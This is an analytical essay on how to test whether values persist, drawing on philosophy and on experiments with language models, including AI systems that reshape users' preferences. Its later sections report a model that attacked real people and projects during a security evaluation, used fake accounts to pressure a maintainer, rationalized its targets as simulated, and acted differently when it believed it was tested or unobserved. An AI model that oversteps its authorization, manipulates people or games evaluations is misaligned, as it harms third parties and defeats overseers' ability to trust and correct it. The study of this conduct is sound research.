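*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. In one example, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. If the assistant aims to maximize her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health might be easier than keeping her eating well. She would end up truly satisfied, though her earlier self might be horrified.

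In the model, time runs in steps from t = 0 to t = H − 1. At step t the person is in a cognitive state θt, which covers preferences, beliefs, mood and anything else that affects how they evaluate things. The AI's action can change the world and the person's cognitive state. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which gives a score to each thing that might happen. R(θ, t) is the score that a person in state θ gives to what happens at step t, even if they are not in that state at step t. For example, a sober man can have firm views about whether his friends should hand him his car keys when he is drunk.

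To evaluate a whole course of action, someone has to choose which θ scores each step. Carroll and colleagues compare several choices, including these five:

| Reference | Who scores each step | Total score, summed over all steps |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | The person at the start | Σ R(θ0, t) |
| Real-time | The person at that step | Σ R(θt, t) |
| Final | The person at the end | Σ R(θH, t) |
| Natural-shift | The person as they would have been at that step if the AI had done nothing | Σ Σθ P(θt = θ if the AI does nothing) × R(θ, t) |
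| Privileged | One self that the designer considers correct | Σ R(θ*, t) |

The second sum in the natural-shift formula runs over the states the person might have been in, weighting each by its probability. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is an example of a privileged reference.

In the main example, Bob starts as a sceptic about conspiracy theories. At each step, the AI can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a believer by the next step, or do nothing, which leaves him a sceptic or turns him back into one. The sceptic scores a step 10 if the AI does nothing and −100 if it shows him the content. The believer scores a step −100 if the AI does nothing and 100 if it shows him the content. Each self scores every step this way, including the steps when Bob is the other self.

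Over three steps, the totals are:

| Reference | AI shows the content every time | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | −300 | 30 |
| Real-time | 100 | 30 |
| Final | 300 | 30 |
| Natural-shift | −300 | 30 |
| Privileged (sceptic) | −300 | 30 |
| Privileged (believer) | 300 | −300 |

On the real-time reference, the sceptic scores the first step −100, and the believer scores each of the next two 100. Over two steps the total would be 0, against 20 for doing nothing, so converting Bob scores higher only if the AI has at least three steps. On the final reference, converting him scores higher even with one step, because the believer scores the step that created him.

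The initial and natural-shift references agree here because Bob would have remained a sceptic if left alone. They differ if he starts as a believer. The initial reference then favours showing him conspiracies for ever, even if a chance event later makes him a sceptic. The natural-shift reference uses the sceptic's scores from the second step on, because the believer would have lost his beliefs without the AI.

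An AI guided by someone's initial values can destroy those values. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An AI could motivate him, but once he was living as a poet he would hate it and score every step at −10. Under the initial reference, the AI should make him a poet and keep him one, even though this destroys his ambition to be one. The same is true under the natural-shift reference, while under the real-time reference the AI should leave him alone. Under the final reference, it should motivate him until the last step and then stop, presumably so that the self who looks back admires poetry again.

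### From optimizing to testing

Carroll and colleagues ask what an AI should optimize when it can change the person it serves, not whether anyone's values persisted. Their reference points have to be adapted to answer the second question, and some adapt better than others.

The initial reference uses the earlier profile as the standard, which is the ordinary comparison, and the final reference uses the later profile. The natural-shift reference compares the agent's values with what they would have been if conditions hadn't changed. Daniel's sister could estimate this from a control group of people who stayed in their old jobs. Even if the control group changed as much as Daniel did, his values still didn't persist.

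The real-time reference can't test whether values persisted, because it judges each self by the values that self holds at the time. A man who adopted a new set of values every Monday would never depart from the standard. At most, the test can show whether he lives up to the values he has that week. If a privileged reference uses values from outside the agent, it tests conformity to those values. If the values come from an idealization procedure, the tester is using endorsed values again and still has to decide whether to idealize Daniel as he was in February or in October.

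A different reward function doesn't always mean different values. The cognitive state in the model includes beliefs and moods because the methods AI researchers use to learn what people want also capture these. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to count a change in someone's beliefs about the world as a change in their reward function, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate the two in practice.

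They also give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want while she is tired but does want once she is energized. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with the tired Diana in place of the sceptic and the energized Diana in place of the believer. Yet many people would side with Bob's earlier self and Diana's later one. No rule that uses only the scores can agree with them in both cases, so whatever makes Bob's change worse than Diana's must be something the scores don't measure.

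### Four philosophers on changing selves

Parfit says that when he was young he most wanted to be a poet, and that this desire wasn't conditional on his continuing to have it (quoted in Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves*, 2018). He later lost the desire and wondered whether it still gave him a reason to write poems. Many philosophers think such past desires give us no reason to act. Richard Brandt, for example, thought it would be strange to decide what to do partly on the basis of what one had wanted ten years earlier.

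Parfit also described a *present-aim theory*, on which people should act on the aims they have now. If a tester followed it, the baseline would be whatever Daniel valued at the time of the test, so he would be right both when he condemned the change in February and when he approved of it in October. More helpfully, Parfit argued that what often matters between an earlier and a later self is how much their beliefs, memories and experiences overlap, not just that they are the same person. On this view, Daniel in February might have considerable authority over Daniel in October, but much less over himself at eighty.

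Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, observes that he wants to be honest and healthy in the future even if he has by then become dishonest and lazy. In the first interview, in February, Daniel's sister could ask him whether he wants to be honest in October even if he has stopped caring about it. If he says yes, a later change of heart is a loss by his February standards. If he wants it only for as long as he cares about it, his desire is conditional, and his February self has little reason to object.

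Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, argues that what you prudentially ought to do depends on how you feel about a life while leading it, not on how you would have felt about a life you never led. He imagines a philosopher choosing between a teaching job in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden, who will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. In another case, someone will regret marrying if they marry and regret staying single if they don't. In both cases the person's attitudes depend on the choice, so they give no fixed standard for comparing the two lives.

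Suppose, using one of Bykvist's sets of numbers, that the philosopher in Oxford would rate his life there at 0 and life as a fiddler at −2. As a fiddler, he would rate fiddling at 8 and Oxford at 6. On Bykvist's view, only the ratings he would give each life while living it matter. These are 0 for Oxford, which means he would be neutral about that life, and 8 for fiddling, which means he would favour it.

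Bykvist's model assumes that attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life, so it doesn't cover Daniel, whose attitudes changed within one life. If we extend it to him, the October Daniel should judge how things are going in October. This is close to the real-time reference and has the same difficulty with Bob, who is delighted to be a believer. Bykvist could exclude the believer's attitudes, since he assumes that only rational, autonomous and authentic ones count. But a tester would then need to know which changes leave someone's attitudes authentic, and the two Daniels disagree about that.

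Pettigrew wants every self to have a say. For each outcome, he takes the value that each past, present and future self gives it, multiplies it by that self's weight, and adds up the results. With two selves, this is

V = α × U(earlier) + (1 − α) × U(later)

where α is the earlier self's weight. If the outcome is uncertain, he averages V over the possibilities according to their probabilities.

His example is Aneri, who is choosing between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. Police work would frustrate her as she is now, but she would probably come to value conformity more and be slightly happier there than in conservation. Suppose her present self gives conservation 8 and the police 3, and the self she would become in the police gives the police 9. If she chooses conservation, her values stay the same and both selves give it 8. If her present self has weight α and her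 later self has weight 1 − α, the police job scores 3α + 9(1 − α), or 9 − 6α, so she should join the police only if α is below one sixth.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew finds few rational limits on the weights, and the ones he defends are closer to moral requirements. In his example, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician and gave up time with friends to practise and study. Then she lost interest in music and wanted to study physics, at a university that would not have admitted her without that work. Pettigrew argues that a person who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by her past selves owes some weight to what they wanted. He discusses Robert Nozick's objection to similar principles between people, that nobody can throw books into your house and then demand payment for them. Pettigrew's argument also depends on the idea that we can still benefit someone whose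 life, or whose time as a particular self, is over. *Prudence and past selves* (2017) likewise argues that we can benefit past selves, and that traditional accounts of prudence can't easily accommodate such benefits.

Weighting is a bad way to build a reference for a persistence test, though it makes sense for someone choosing a career. If the tester blends Daniel's two endorsed profiles equally, the reference gives honesty and loyalty 0.5 each. His October profile is 0.1 away from that, within the tolerance his sister set, so he passes. The distance from the later profile to the blend is α times the distance between the two profiles, so a tester can bring any change within the tolerance by giving the earlier self a small enough weight.

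L. A. Paul doubts that either self is qualified to judge. Paul studies *transformative experiences*, such as becoming a parent, which can teach people something they couldn't have learned in advance and also change what they care about. As Carroll and colleagues summarize Paul's view, there is no rational basis for decisions that change the self like this. Pettigrew offered his weighted average partly as a reply, but Paul did not find it convincing. If Paul is right, the earlier self may know too little to serve as the standard, and the later self is partly a product of the change the tester is trying to assess. A tester could still measure how much the two selves' values differ, but would have no grounds for calling the difference a gain or a loss.

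*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that anchoring people to their current values may prevent the experiences through which values often change. This risk is also a reason not to treat persistence as a goal.

### When is a change illegitimate?

Daniel's sister needs two profiles and a tolerance to say that his values changed, but she needs to know how the change came about to call it illegitimate. Values can change legitimately, and illegitimate influence can also keep them the same. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot might encourage these patterns although he would otherwise have come to question them. Charlie's values would then persist only because the chatbot had kept him from changing his mind.

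Sometimes a person's values may only appear to have changed. Pettigrew describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants to call a priest. Pettigrew thinks that Bill's values are the same as ever and that fear is interfering with how he acts on them. Brenda, another atheist, converts after days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, when she believes she has many years to live. She is fatally injured on the way home and asks for a priest. Her values do seem to have changed, and nothing seems wrong with how they changed. These are Pettigrew's intuitions about imaginary people, but they illustrate how the same request could come from fear or from a change in values. If Bill's fear passed and he sent the priest away, that would support Pettigrew's reading of him.

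*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) takes a similar approach to people's moral judgements, arguing that the right response to a change depends on its cause. An AI should follow people's later, better-formed answers if they were still working out what they preferred, but it shouldn't treat random variation in their answers as a new preference. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several tests for whether a change is legitimate, and each gives the wrong answer in some cases.

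One possible mark of a legitimate change in values is that the earlier self endorsed it beforehand. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything, but he would like to value it a little less. He expects this to happen if he spends more time with his friend Gail, who has a better balance. If it does, his earlier self can hardly object. But this test also gives the earlier self a veto when the earlier self is the one with the problem. Charlie would have refused in advance to give up his unhealthy patterns of thought, so the test would make his recovery illegitimate. Public health campaigns against smoking would often fail it too.

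Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgment. Bob the believer is the obvious counterexample, because the conspiracy content also changed the self who judges. Later approval can be a poor guide even without manipulation. Pettigrew imagines Deborah, who has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She would probably love a child she conceived now so much that she wouldn't exchange that child for any other, but this hardly shows that she was right not to wait.

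In later work, Pettigrew suggested a stronger condition for nudges, that the person endorse the change both before and after it. This rules out Bob's conversion because he objects while he is still a sceptic. The condition is still too strict for Charlie, who doesn't endorse the change beforehand, and it can also be too lenient. Suppose a cult leader persuades Maria that her parents stole her inheritance. She asks for help to stop loving them, the leader provides it, and afterwards she is glad. Maria meets the condition only because she believes the lie both before and after the change.

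One test is whether the earlier self would accept the process that changes its values. Daniel might accept a week away with his bank statements as a fair way to change his mind, without knowing where it would lead. This avoids asking the earlier self to approve of values it may not understand. But a recruit can knowingly agree to a month of isolation, little sleep and constant praise for obedience, and come out wanting only to obey. The test can also be too strict, since Brenda went to Rome to look at art and never agreed to any process that might change her religion. Kanwal and Tran go beyond acceptance and want changes in people's values to be coherent and reflectively endorsed, to rest on good evidence, and to stay within limits that guard against manipulation. Maria's change would fail the evidence requirement, and the recruit's would probably fail the one on manipulation, if the tester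 can say where manipulation begins.

The marks are therefore more useful as evidence than as definitions. Daniel's sister could report the 0.2 first, then add that in February he didn't want the change, that in October he approves of it, and that his manager had been praising him for covering for colleagues. Readers could use the same report whether they side with Daniel's judgment in February or in October.

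### Letting every self object

Carroll and colleagues also try to avoid choosing between selves. They call a course of action *unambiguously desirable* if every reachable self gives it at least as high a total score as it gives to the AI doing nothing:

total for θ if the AI acts ≥ total for θ if the AI does nothing, for every reachable θ

A self is reachable if at least one course of action open to the AI could produce it. Among the options that pass, the AI should choose one for which no other passing option would be better for some self without being worse for another. The rule extends Pettigrew's before-and-after condition to plans with many steps and many possible selves.

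In Bob's case it requires the AI to leave him alone. Each time the AI shows him the content, the sceptic's total falls by 110, from 10 to −100, and nothing makes up for the loss. The believer would score three steps of being left alone at −300, but can't object, because doing nothing is the point of comparison. For the same reason, Diana's trainer may never nudge her and Derek's AI may never encourage him to write.

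The rule becomes stricter as the number of reachable selves grows. If ten selves each had a 90% chance of approving of a plan, and their opinions were independent, the chance that all ten approved would be about 35%. The rule also lets selves that may never exist block a plan. Suppose an AI could teach Bob statistics, which the sceptic would welcome and the believer would hate. The believer could block the lessons just because the AI could have shown Bob conspiracy content, even if it never did.

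It may also be unclear what counts as doing nothing, since a news feed, for example, has to show something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. If the default were clickbait, the comparison would favour clickbait instead.

Applied to changes in values, this rule would rule out most of the interesting ones, because the self who held the old values usually objects. The objection of Daniel's February self is enough to rule out his change. Giang's could pass if no other self he might become would object. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express a wish like Giang's, because its reward functions score what happens to a person but not the replacement of one reward function by another.

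## What tests on language models show under each baseline

Few of the many experiments on what language models value compare the same kind of evidence before and after a change. Most compare what a model says with what it chooses at a single point in time (S0 with R0).

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) compared stated values with later stated values (S0 with S1). Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini-3 Pro, could edit their own system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Each model did nine runs, 54 in total, and each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a version, tried it out in conversations with a copy of itself, and then either adopted it or declared that no further change would help. In some runs the model was told to make itself better, in some it was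 told to make itself happier, and in others it was given no goal.

By one count, a core of stated values persisted. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared as values in at least five of every model's nine runs, and were already in the first version that models adopted. Helpfulness fell just short of that threshold because GPT-4o's prompts included it as a value in only four runs.

The count is lenient, since it can include a value that appears in five runs and is missing from four. When Stroganov tracked vocabulary across versions, 22 of the 54 runs lost at least one of four word groups (for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) present in an earlier version. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 269 words in its first version to eight in its last: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." A keyword count records this as a loss of helpfulness, though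 a human reader might see "thinking together" as a way of being helpful.

Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without a self-written prompt, which gives a proper baseline. Each model's final prompts resembled its own original answers more than any other model's original answers. This is a weak test of persistence, because a model's values could change a great deal and still be closer to its own original answers than to another model's.

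Stroganov points out that none of this establishes stable behaviour. One GPT-4o run went on for 101 versions without stopping. The core values stayed in the prompt, but about 30% of its distinct words changed each time, and GPT-4o called one rewrite a "remarkable evolution" when it had mostly swapped adjectives. To test whether such rewrites mattered, Stroganov had models answer the same question under an old prompt and its replacement. The same model then judged the answers blind, in both orders. GPT-4o did not prefer the same answer in both orders in any of 20 comparisons. GPT-5.1 preferred the older prompt's answer in 8 of 18 comparisons and the newer one's in 3.

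The judges rated quality, not values, so these results don't show whether any model became less honest. But if GPT-4o can keep rewriting its prompt without detectably changing its answers, and GPT-5.1 can make its answers worse while professing the same values, then the wording of a prompt is a poor guide to how a model behaves.

There is a fair case that Claude Opus 4.5 was reflecting when it rewrote its own instructions. It discarded 72% of its drafts, and in one test it questioned a copy of itself until the copy admitted to making up a criticism. GPT-4o discarded under 4%, and its follow-up questions mostly changed the subject. However, none of the 631 notes from the self-improvement runs, including those from Opus 4.5, mentioned that one answer might have beaten another by luck.

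Gemini-3 Pro had a different problem, which was that its endorsements kept reversing. When told to make itself happier, it repeatedly invented personas that criticized the previous one. In one run, the Gardener replaced the Weaver, complaining that a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow, and a few versions later the Weaver returned. An endorsement that reverses this often would not reliably pass a retest. The goal also affected the result. Of the 18 final prompts that models wrote in pursuit of happiness, eight no longer mentioned a user, even though the models were assistants meant to serve one.

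If the rewriting is reflection, Stroganov compared stated values with endorsed ones. If it is a change of conditions, he compared stated values before and after it. The example of the altruist and her novel raises the same question. The second reading is safer because there was no separate change that could have tested whether reflectively endorsed values persisted.

### Caution learned from small gambles

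If an AI system has goals its developer didn't intend but strongly dislikes risk, it should prefer a good chance of modest pay for cooperating to a small chance of seizing a fortune. Developers can safely train this caution only on small gambles, so they need to know whether it persists when the stakes are far higher.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They trained it on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it imaginary prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. These are the rates at which it chose the safe option at the highest stakes:

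| Training | Safe choices |
|---|---|
| None | about 2% |
| Imitating worked answers | about 70% |
| The same, with some exactly tied options | about 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| No retraining, but adjusting the model's internal activity as it answers | 39% |

The results were similar for four other models. But the table compares trained models with an untrained one at the same stakes, so it shows the effect of the training. A test of persistence compares the trained model's choices at low and high stakes (R0 with R1), and the tester has to know what unchanged caution would look like.

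Zhang and colleagues trained towards a precise target, known as constant absolute risk aversion. An agent with this attitude values an amount of money x at

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

where x is in dollars. Its attitude to risk never changes, but its choices look more timid as the stakes grow. Take an even chance of winning a prize or nothing:

| Prize | Sure amount the agent would accept instead | Shortfall from the average winnings |
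|---|---|---|
| $10 | $4.88 | 2.5% |
| $100 | $38 | 24% |
| $1,000 | $69 | 86% |

Beyond about $1,000, extra money adds almost nothing to u. An agent that had fully kept its low-stakes values should therefore take the safer option almost every time at astronomical stakes. The best-performing trained models still gambled in about a third of cases. Their caution partly persisted, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it isn't consistent enough to rely on as a failsafe.

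The same arithmetic complicates a finding about models that were not trained for caution. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports how much several models discounted for risk as average winnings rose from $10 to $10 million. The discount rose from about 5% to about 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from zero to about 8% for GPT 5.6 Sol. For Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, it stayed within 4% of zero throughout. This compares R0 with R1 within each model, across stakes.

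Claude Opus 5's risk attitudes did not persist, whether persistence means the same percentage discount or constant absolute risk aversion. The discount tripled, whereas an agent with constant absolute risk aversion and a 5% discount at $10 would have one close to 100% at $10 million. The tester has to say beforehand which quantity should stay the same. Either way, a company that tried the model on small sums would have learned little about how it would manage large ones.

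The format of the question can matter as much as the size of the prize. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote first-person descriptions of a cautious character for whom extra money and computing power quickly lose their appeal. One copy of a model acted as teacher, with the description in its prompt. Another copy learned to respond to open-ended decisions as the teacher would, and then took the tests without the description.

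The researchers changed the form of those tests by placing the decision within a longer task, having the model act through a software tool, replacing percentages with words like "likely", or removing the list of options. This too compares revealed values with revealed values. On two Qwen models, the best of the character-trained versions made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on examples in the original format. On two Gemma models, the versions trained on examples did as well as the character-trained versions or better. The Qwen figures slightly overstate how well the method works, since they come from the best of twelve descriptions.

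When the options were no longer listed, models trained on examples often answered in their old template and put the whole budget on the gamble. Their training examples were consistent with both "be cautious" and "pick the right item from this kind of list", much as the Deep Value Benchmark tied each moral value to a superficial feature. The larger Gemma model made the opposite mistake after character training. It stayed cautious, but on gambles close to the point where the target agent would be indifferent, it was too cautious every time.

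Dhoot and colleagues also offer some evidence on self-descriptions after fine-tuning, because they used a self-description to change the models' conduct. Statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better in all four models than rules about what to do in a given situation. The training also unintentionally shifted all four models' answers towards immediate rewards, which a test of risk attitudes alone would have missed.

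This experiment tests whether words affect choices. Using stated values as the baseline depends on the opposite link, that a model describes itself differently after its choices change. Researchers can test for this link by training a model on gambles without describing them as cautious or reckless, then asking how it feels about risk. If the model's choices have changed but its answer hasn't, a test that uses the stated baseline will miss the change.

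Evidence from other kinds of training is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misconduct on a test of fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. Training on cases that resembled the test raised scores on it but not on separate audits. They compared conduct before and after training, in situations unlike the training, so the result bears on whether a newly trained value carries over to new situations. In December 2026, however, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations. Both accounts count against testing persistence on material that resembles the training data, because a model can pass such a test without having acquired the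 value.

### People and models on the same two tests

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave the same two tests to 47 Americans and ten models. One was a standard questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values. The other presented dilemmas from Reddit posts, each with a choice of four actions that expressed different values. The profiles from the two tests correlated at 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models.

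This compares S0 with R0 at one time, so it measures a gap but not persistence. It is also weak evidence that people live up to their words better than models do, because each profile contains only ten values and a difference of 0.09 could easily be chance. The choices were only multiple-choice answers to a stranger's problem, and language models had written the options. Huang and colleagues made everyone choose, but Mahajan and colleagues found that the size of the gap can change a lot when models may answer "it depends".

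When people met the same dilemma twice in a session, they gave the same answer only 69% of the time, so some of the gap between their questionnaire answers and their choices must come from inconsistent choices. When the researchers reworded the instructions, the models' scores varied by only about 2.5% on the dilemmas but 9.3% on the questionnaire. The questionnaire was the noisier measure for these models, whereas the behavioural tasks were noisier in research on people's appetite for risk. A tester who borrowed tolerances from human research might so allow too much variation in the models' choices and too little in their questionnaire answers.

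Every pair of models had a correlation of at least 0.99 on the dilemmas, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Rank-order stability is therefore of little use here, because models with nearly identical profiles can't be clearly ranked.

The models' gap doesn't seem to come from a failure to recognize which actions fit a value. When four of them were told to pick the action that best fitted a named value, they were right 89% of the time on average. Accuracy fell when they were told to answer as a person who held that value, by as much as 6.6 percentage points for one value in Gemini-2.5-Pro.

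### Reasoning before answering

If reflection brings conduct into line with values, a model's advice should match its stated values better when it reasons first. Rakshit and colleagues tested this by asking a model, for each dilemma, whether good advice would encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values. The model then wrote the advice twice, once straight away and once after four steps of reasoning, and other models labelled the values in each version. A perfect match with the stated values would score 1, and random labels would score about 0.3.

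| Model | Straight away | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Reasoning lowered the match in three of the four models. Each score again compares S0 with R0, so the experiment measures the same gap with and without reasoning. The scores may be low overall partly because the advice is short. A model can declare eight values worth encouraging, but a few sentences of advice won't express all eight, and a value missing from the advice counts as neutral.

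Rakshit and colleagues call the result pseudo-deliberation, meaning reasoning that looks principled but doesn't govern what follows. The model may instead have learned something about the case as it reasoned, and given advice that fitted its considered view better than its first reaction. Thinking hard about a problem should sometimes lead someone to depart from what they said at the start. To distinguish these readings, the researchers would have to ask for the stated values again after the reasoning and compare the advice with the new answers. That would come closer to comparing E0 with R0.

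They did look at which values carried over from the reasoning into the advice. In GPT-4o, power, achievement and stimulation often appeared in the reasoning but not in the advice, while security and universalism carried over more often. Training may discourage the model from openly recommending self-interest, or the model may be deliberating properly, since considering someone's ambition and then setting it aside is a normal part of giving advice. The first explanation fits better with another result. Rewriting the finished advice improved the match more than correcting the reasoning did, so the reasoning seems to have only a weak influence on the final advice.

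### An attack that the model called harmful

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could break into a simulated computer network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

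In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later replayed the situation in simulations. They gave the model a summary of what it had done so far. They then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful (The Indian Express, *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*). When asked, Mythos 5 often said that an attack would harm real people, yet it frequently attacked in those same situations when left to continue. The researchers also edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the attack rate didn't fall.

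Comparing the model's answers with its attacks measures its stated values (S) against its revealed values (R) at one time. Only the part that edits the summary tests persistence, because it changes the conditions and compares revealed values before (R0) and after (R1) the change.

| Baseline | Verdict | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | Concern for real people seems intact | The question was about harm, with no earlier answer to compare |
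| Revealed | Persisted, as the attack rate didn't fall | The model may not have believed the new information |
| Endorsed | No verdict | Nobody had specified an idealization procedure |

The model behaved badly under both descriptions of the target, so its conduct passed the test for persistence but failed the one for conformity. If a developer reported only that the model's revealed values had persisted, the report would be true but not reassuring.

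The verdict under the stated-values baseline is weaker than it looks, because "this would harm someone" is a claim about the world, and a model can believe it without caring about the harm. The claim counts as a stated value only if the model adds something like "and I shouldn't do that".

The formula from the helping example separates two explanations of the unchanged attack rate. Let p be the probability the model assigns to the target being real, w the weight it puts on not harming people, and g what it gains by continuing its task. The model should hold back when p × w exceeds g. If g is 3 and w is 10, it should stop once p passes 0.3. If w is only 2, it will carry on even when it is certain the target is real. So either the news that the target was real didn't raise p enough, or it raised p but w was too small for that to change the model's behavior.

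The model often concluded in its reasoning that the target was part of a simulation, which supports the first explanation. But its arguments for this were invalid, and it never made the opposite mistake of concluding that a simulated target was real. A model that was honestly confused would presumably make some mistakes of both kinds. AISI calls this pattern motivated reasoning, and it would count as rationalization in the earlier table of eight patterns.

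Anthropic found something similar when it investigated incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence without the rest of the run, they were much more likely to recognize a real system than the model had been during the incident. Edits that made it clearer that the setting was real led the model to admit more possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, which suggests that w wasn't zero and that the model needed the story about a simulation to continue.

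AISI's replays were simulations, so a model that said so was right, even if it argued badly. But the model had acted against real people in July, and Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad conduct in such tests as important evidence, whatever the model says about being in a simulation.

A third explanation is that the model judged and acted in two very different situations. One copy was asked about harm, while another was deep in a difficult task with a plan half carried out. The hurried seminarians would probably also have agreed, if someone had stopped them to ask, that a groaning man might need help. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's own review of the AISI incident, the model was very hard to redirect once the attack had begun, even after it learned that it was on the wrong path and dealing with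 real developers.

Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar results in models from other companies, but the pattern isn't universal. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it correctly believed was real, assuming that the exercise allowed it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. In that case, a change in what the model believed did change its choices, as one would expect of an agent that gives some weight to permission.

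### How testing a model differs from testing a person

Daniel's sister can't send him back to February to see what he would have done without the sales job, but she could rerun a model from an earlier point. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic reran the AISI incident from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of the reruns. For three other models, the figure was between 0% and 13%.

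Rerunning a model can show that a good result was lucky. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model realized that its target was real and stopped at once. It passed on the evidence of that run, but when researchers reran it from the same transcript, it continued the attack most of the time. A person who does the right thing once may also have come close to doing otherwise, but we can't rerun a person to find out.

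But the rate depends on where the rerun starts. In AISI's original exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. The 83% applies once the model has already got into a particular situation, while the 21% includes runs that never reached it, so neither is a general rate of misbehaviour. Runs aren't always independent, either. One agent in AISI's exercise left accounts and other material online that later agents found and used. A tester who treats every run as an independent sample may therefore count one agent's bad idea several times.

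Developers can also train a model's words and its choices separately. They can train it on examples of how to describe itself and leave its decisions in long tasks almost unchanged. Words and choices are sometimes linked, and in experiments by Dhoot and colleagues, a description of a cautious character did change how models gambled. But a tester can't assume that link. Daniel can learn to talk about honesty without practising it, but his words and choices come from one history and he has to live with both. If his words stay the same for years, that is at least some reason to expect his conduct to stay the same too. A model's words may stay the same just because the developer trained them to.

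Another problem is that models can recognize a test. Darley and Batson's students did not know that the man in the doorway was part of an experiment, but models often say that they are in a simulation. This can make their behaviour worse or better. A model may see no reason to hold back if it thinks the victim is imaginary, or may behave better than it otherwise would if it thinks somebody is grading its conduct. It can also hold both beliefs at once.

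This makes it hard to interpret the improvement in newer models. In Anthropic's replication of one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being tested. Anthropic has some evidence for the training explanation, since adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a held-out evaluation. But whenever the two newer models took harmful actions, they had first said, correctly, that the setting was simulated. AISI also can't rule out that models act differently in its tests of whether they undermine safety research because they know they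 are being evaluated.

Comparing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 tests persistence only if a model and its successor count as one agent. To test either model, a tester could keep the possible harm fixed and vary only the signs of an evaluation. If the attack rate changes with those signs, the earlier low rate depended on the model detecting the test.

Endorsed values are the hardest baseline to use, because it isn't clear what counts as a model's reflection. It could be the reasoning a model writes before acting, but models don't always write down everything they are thinking, and in the July incidents the reasoning looked more like an excuse. Anthropic initially said that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude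 said it believed.

Another candidate baseline is the answer a model gives when somebody questions it afterwards, but this answer depends on the audience. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. This looks like social desirability again, and it means that asking once, in one setting, won't give a considered view.

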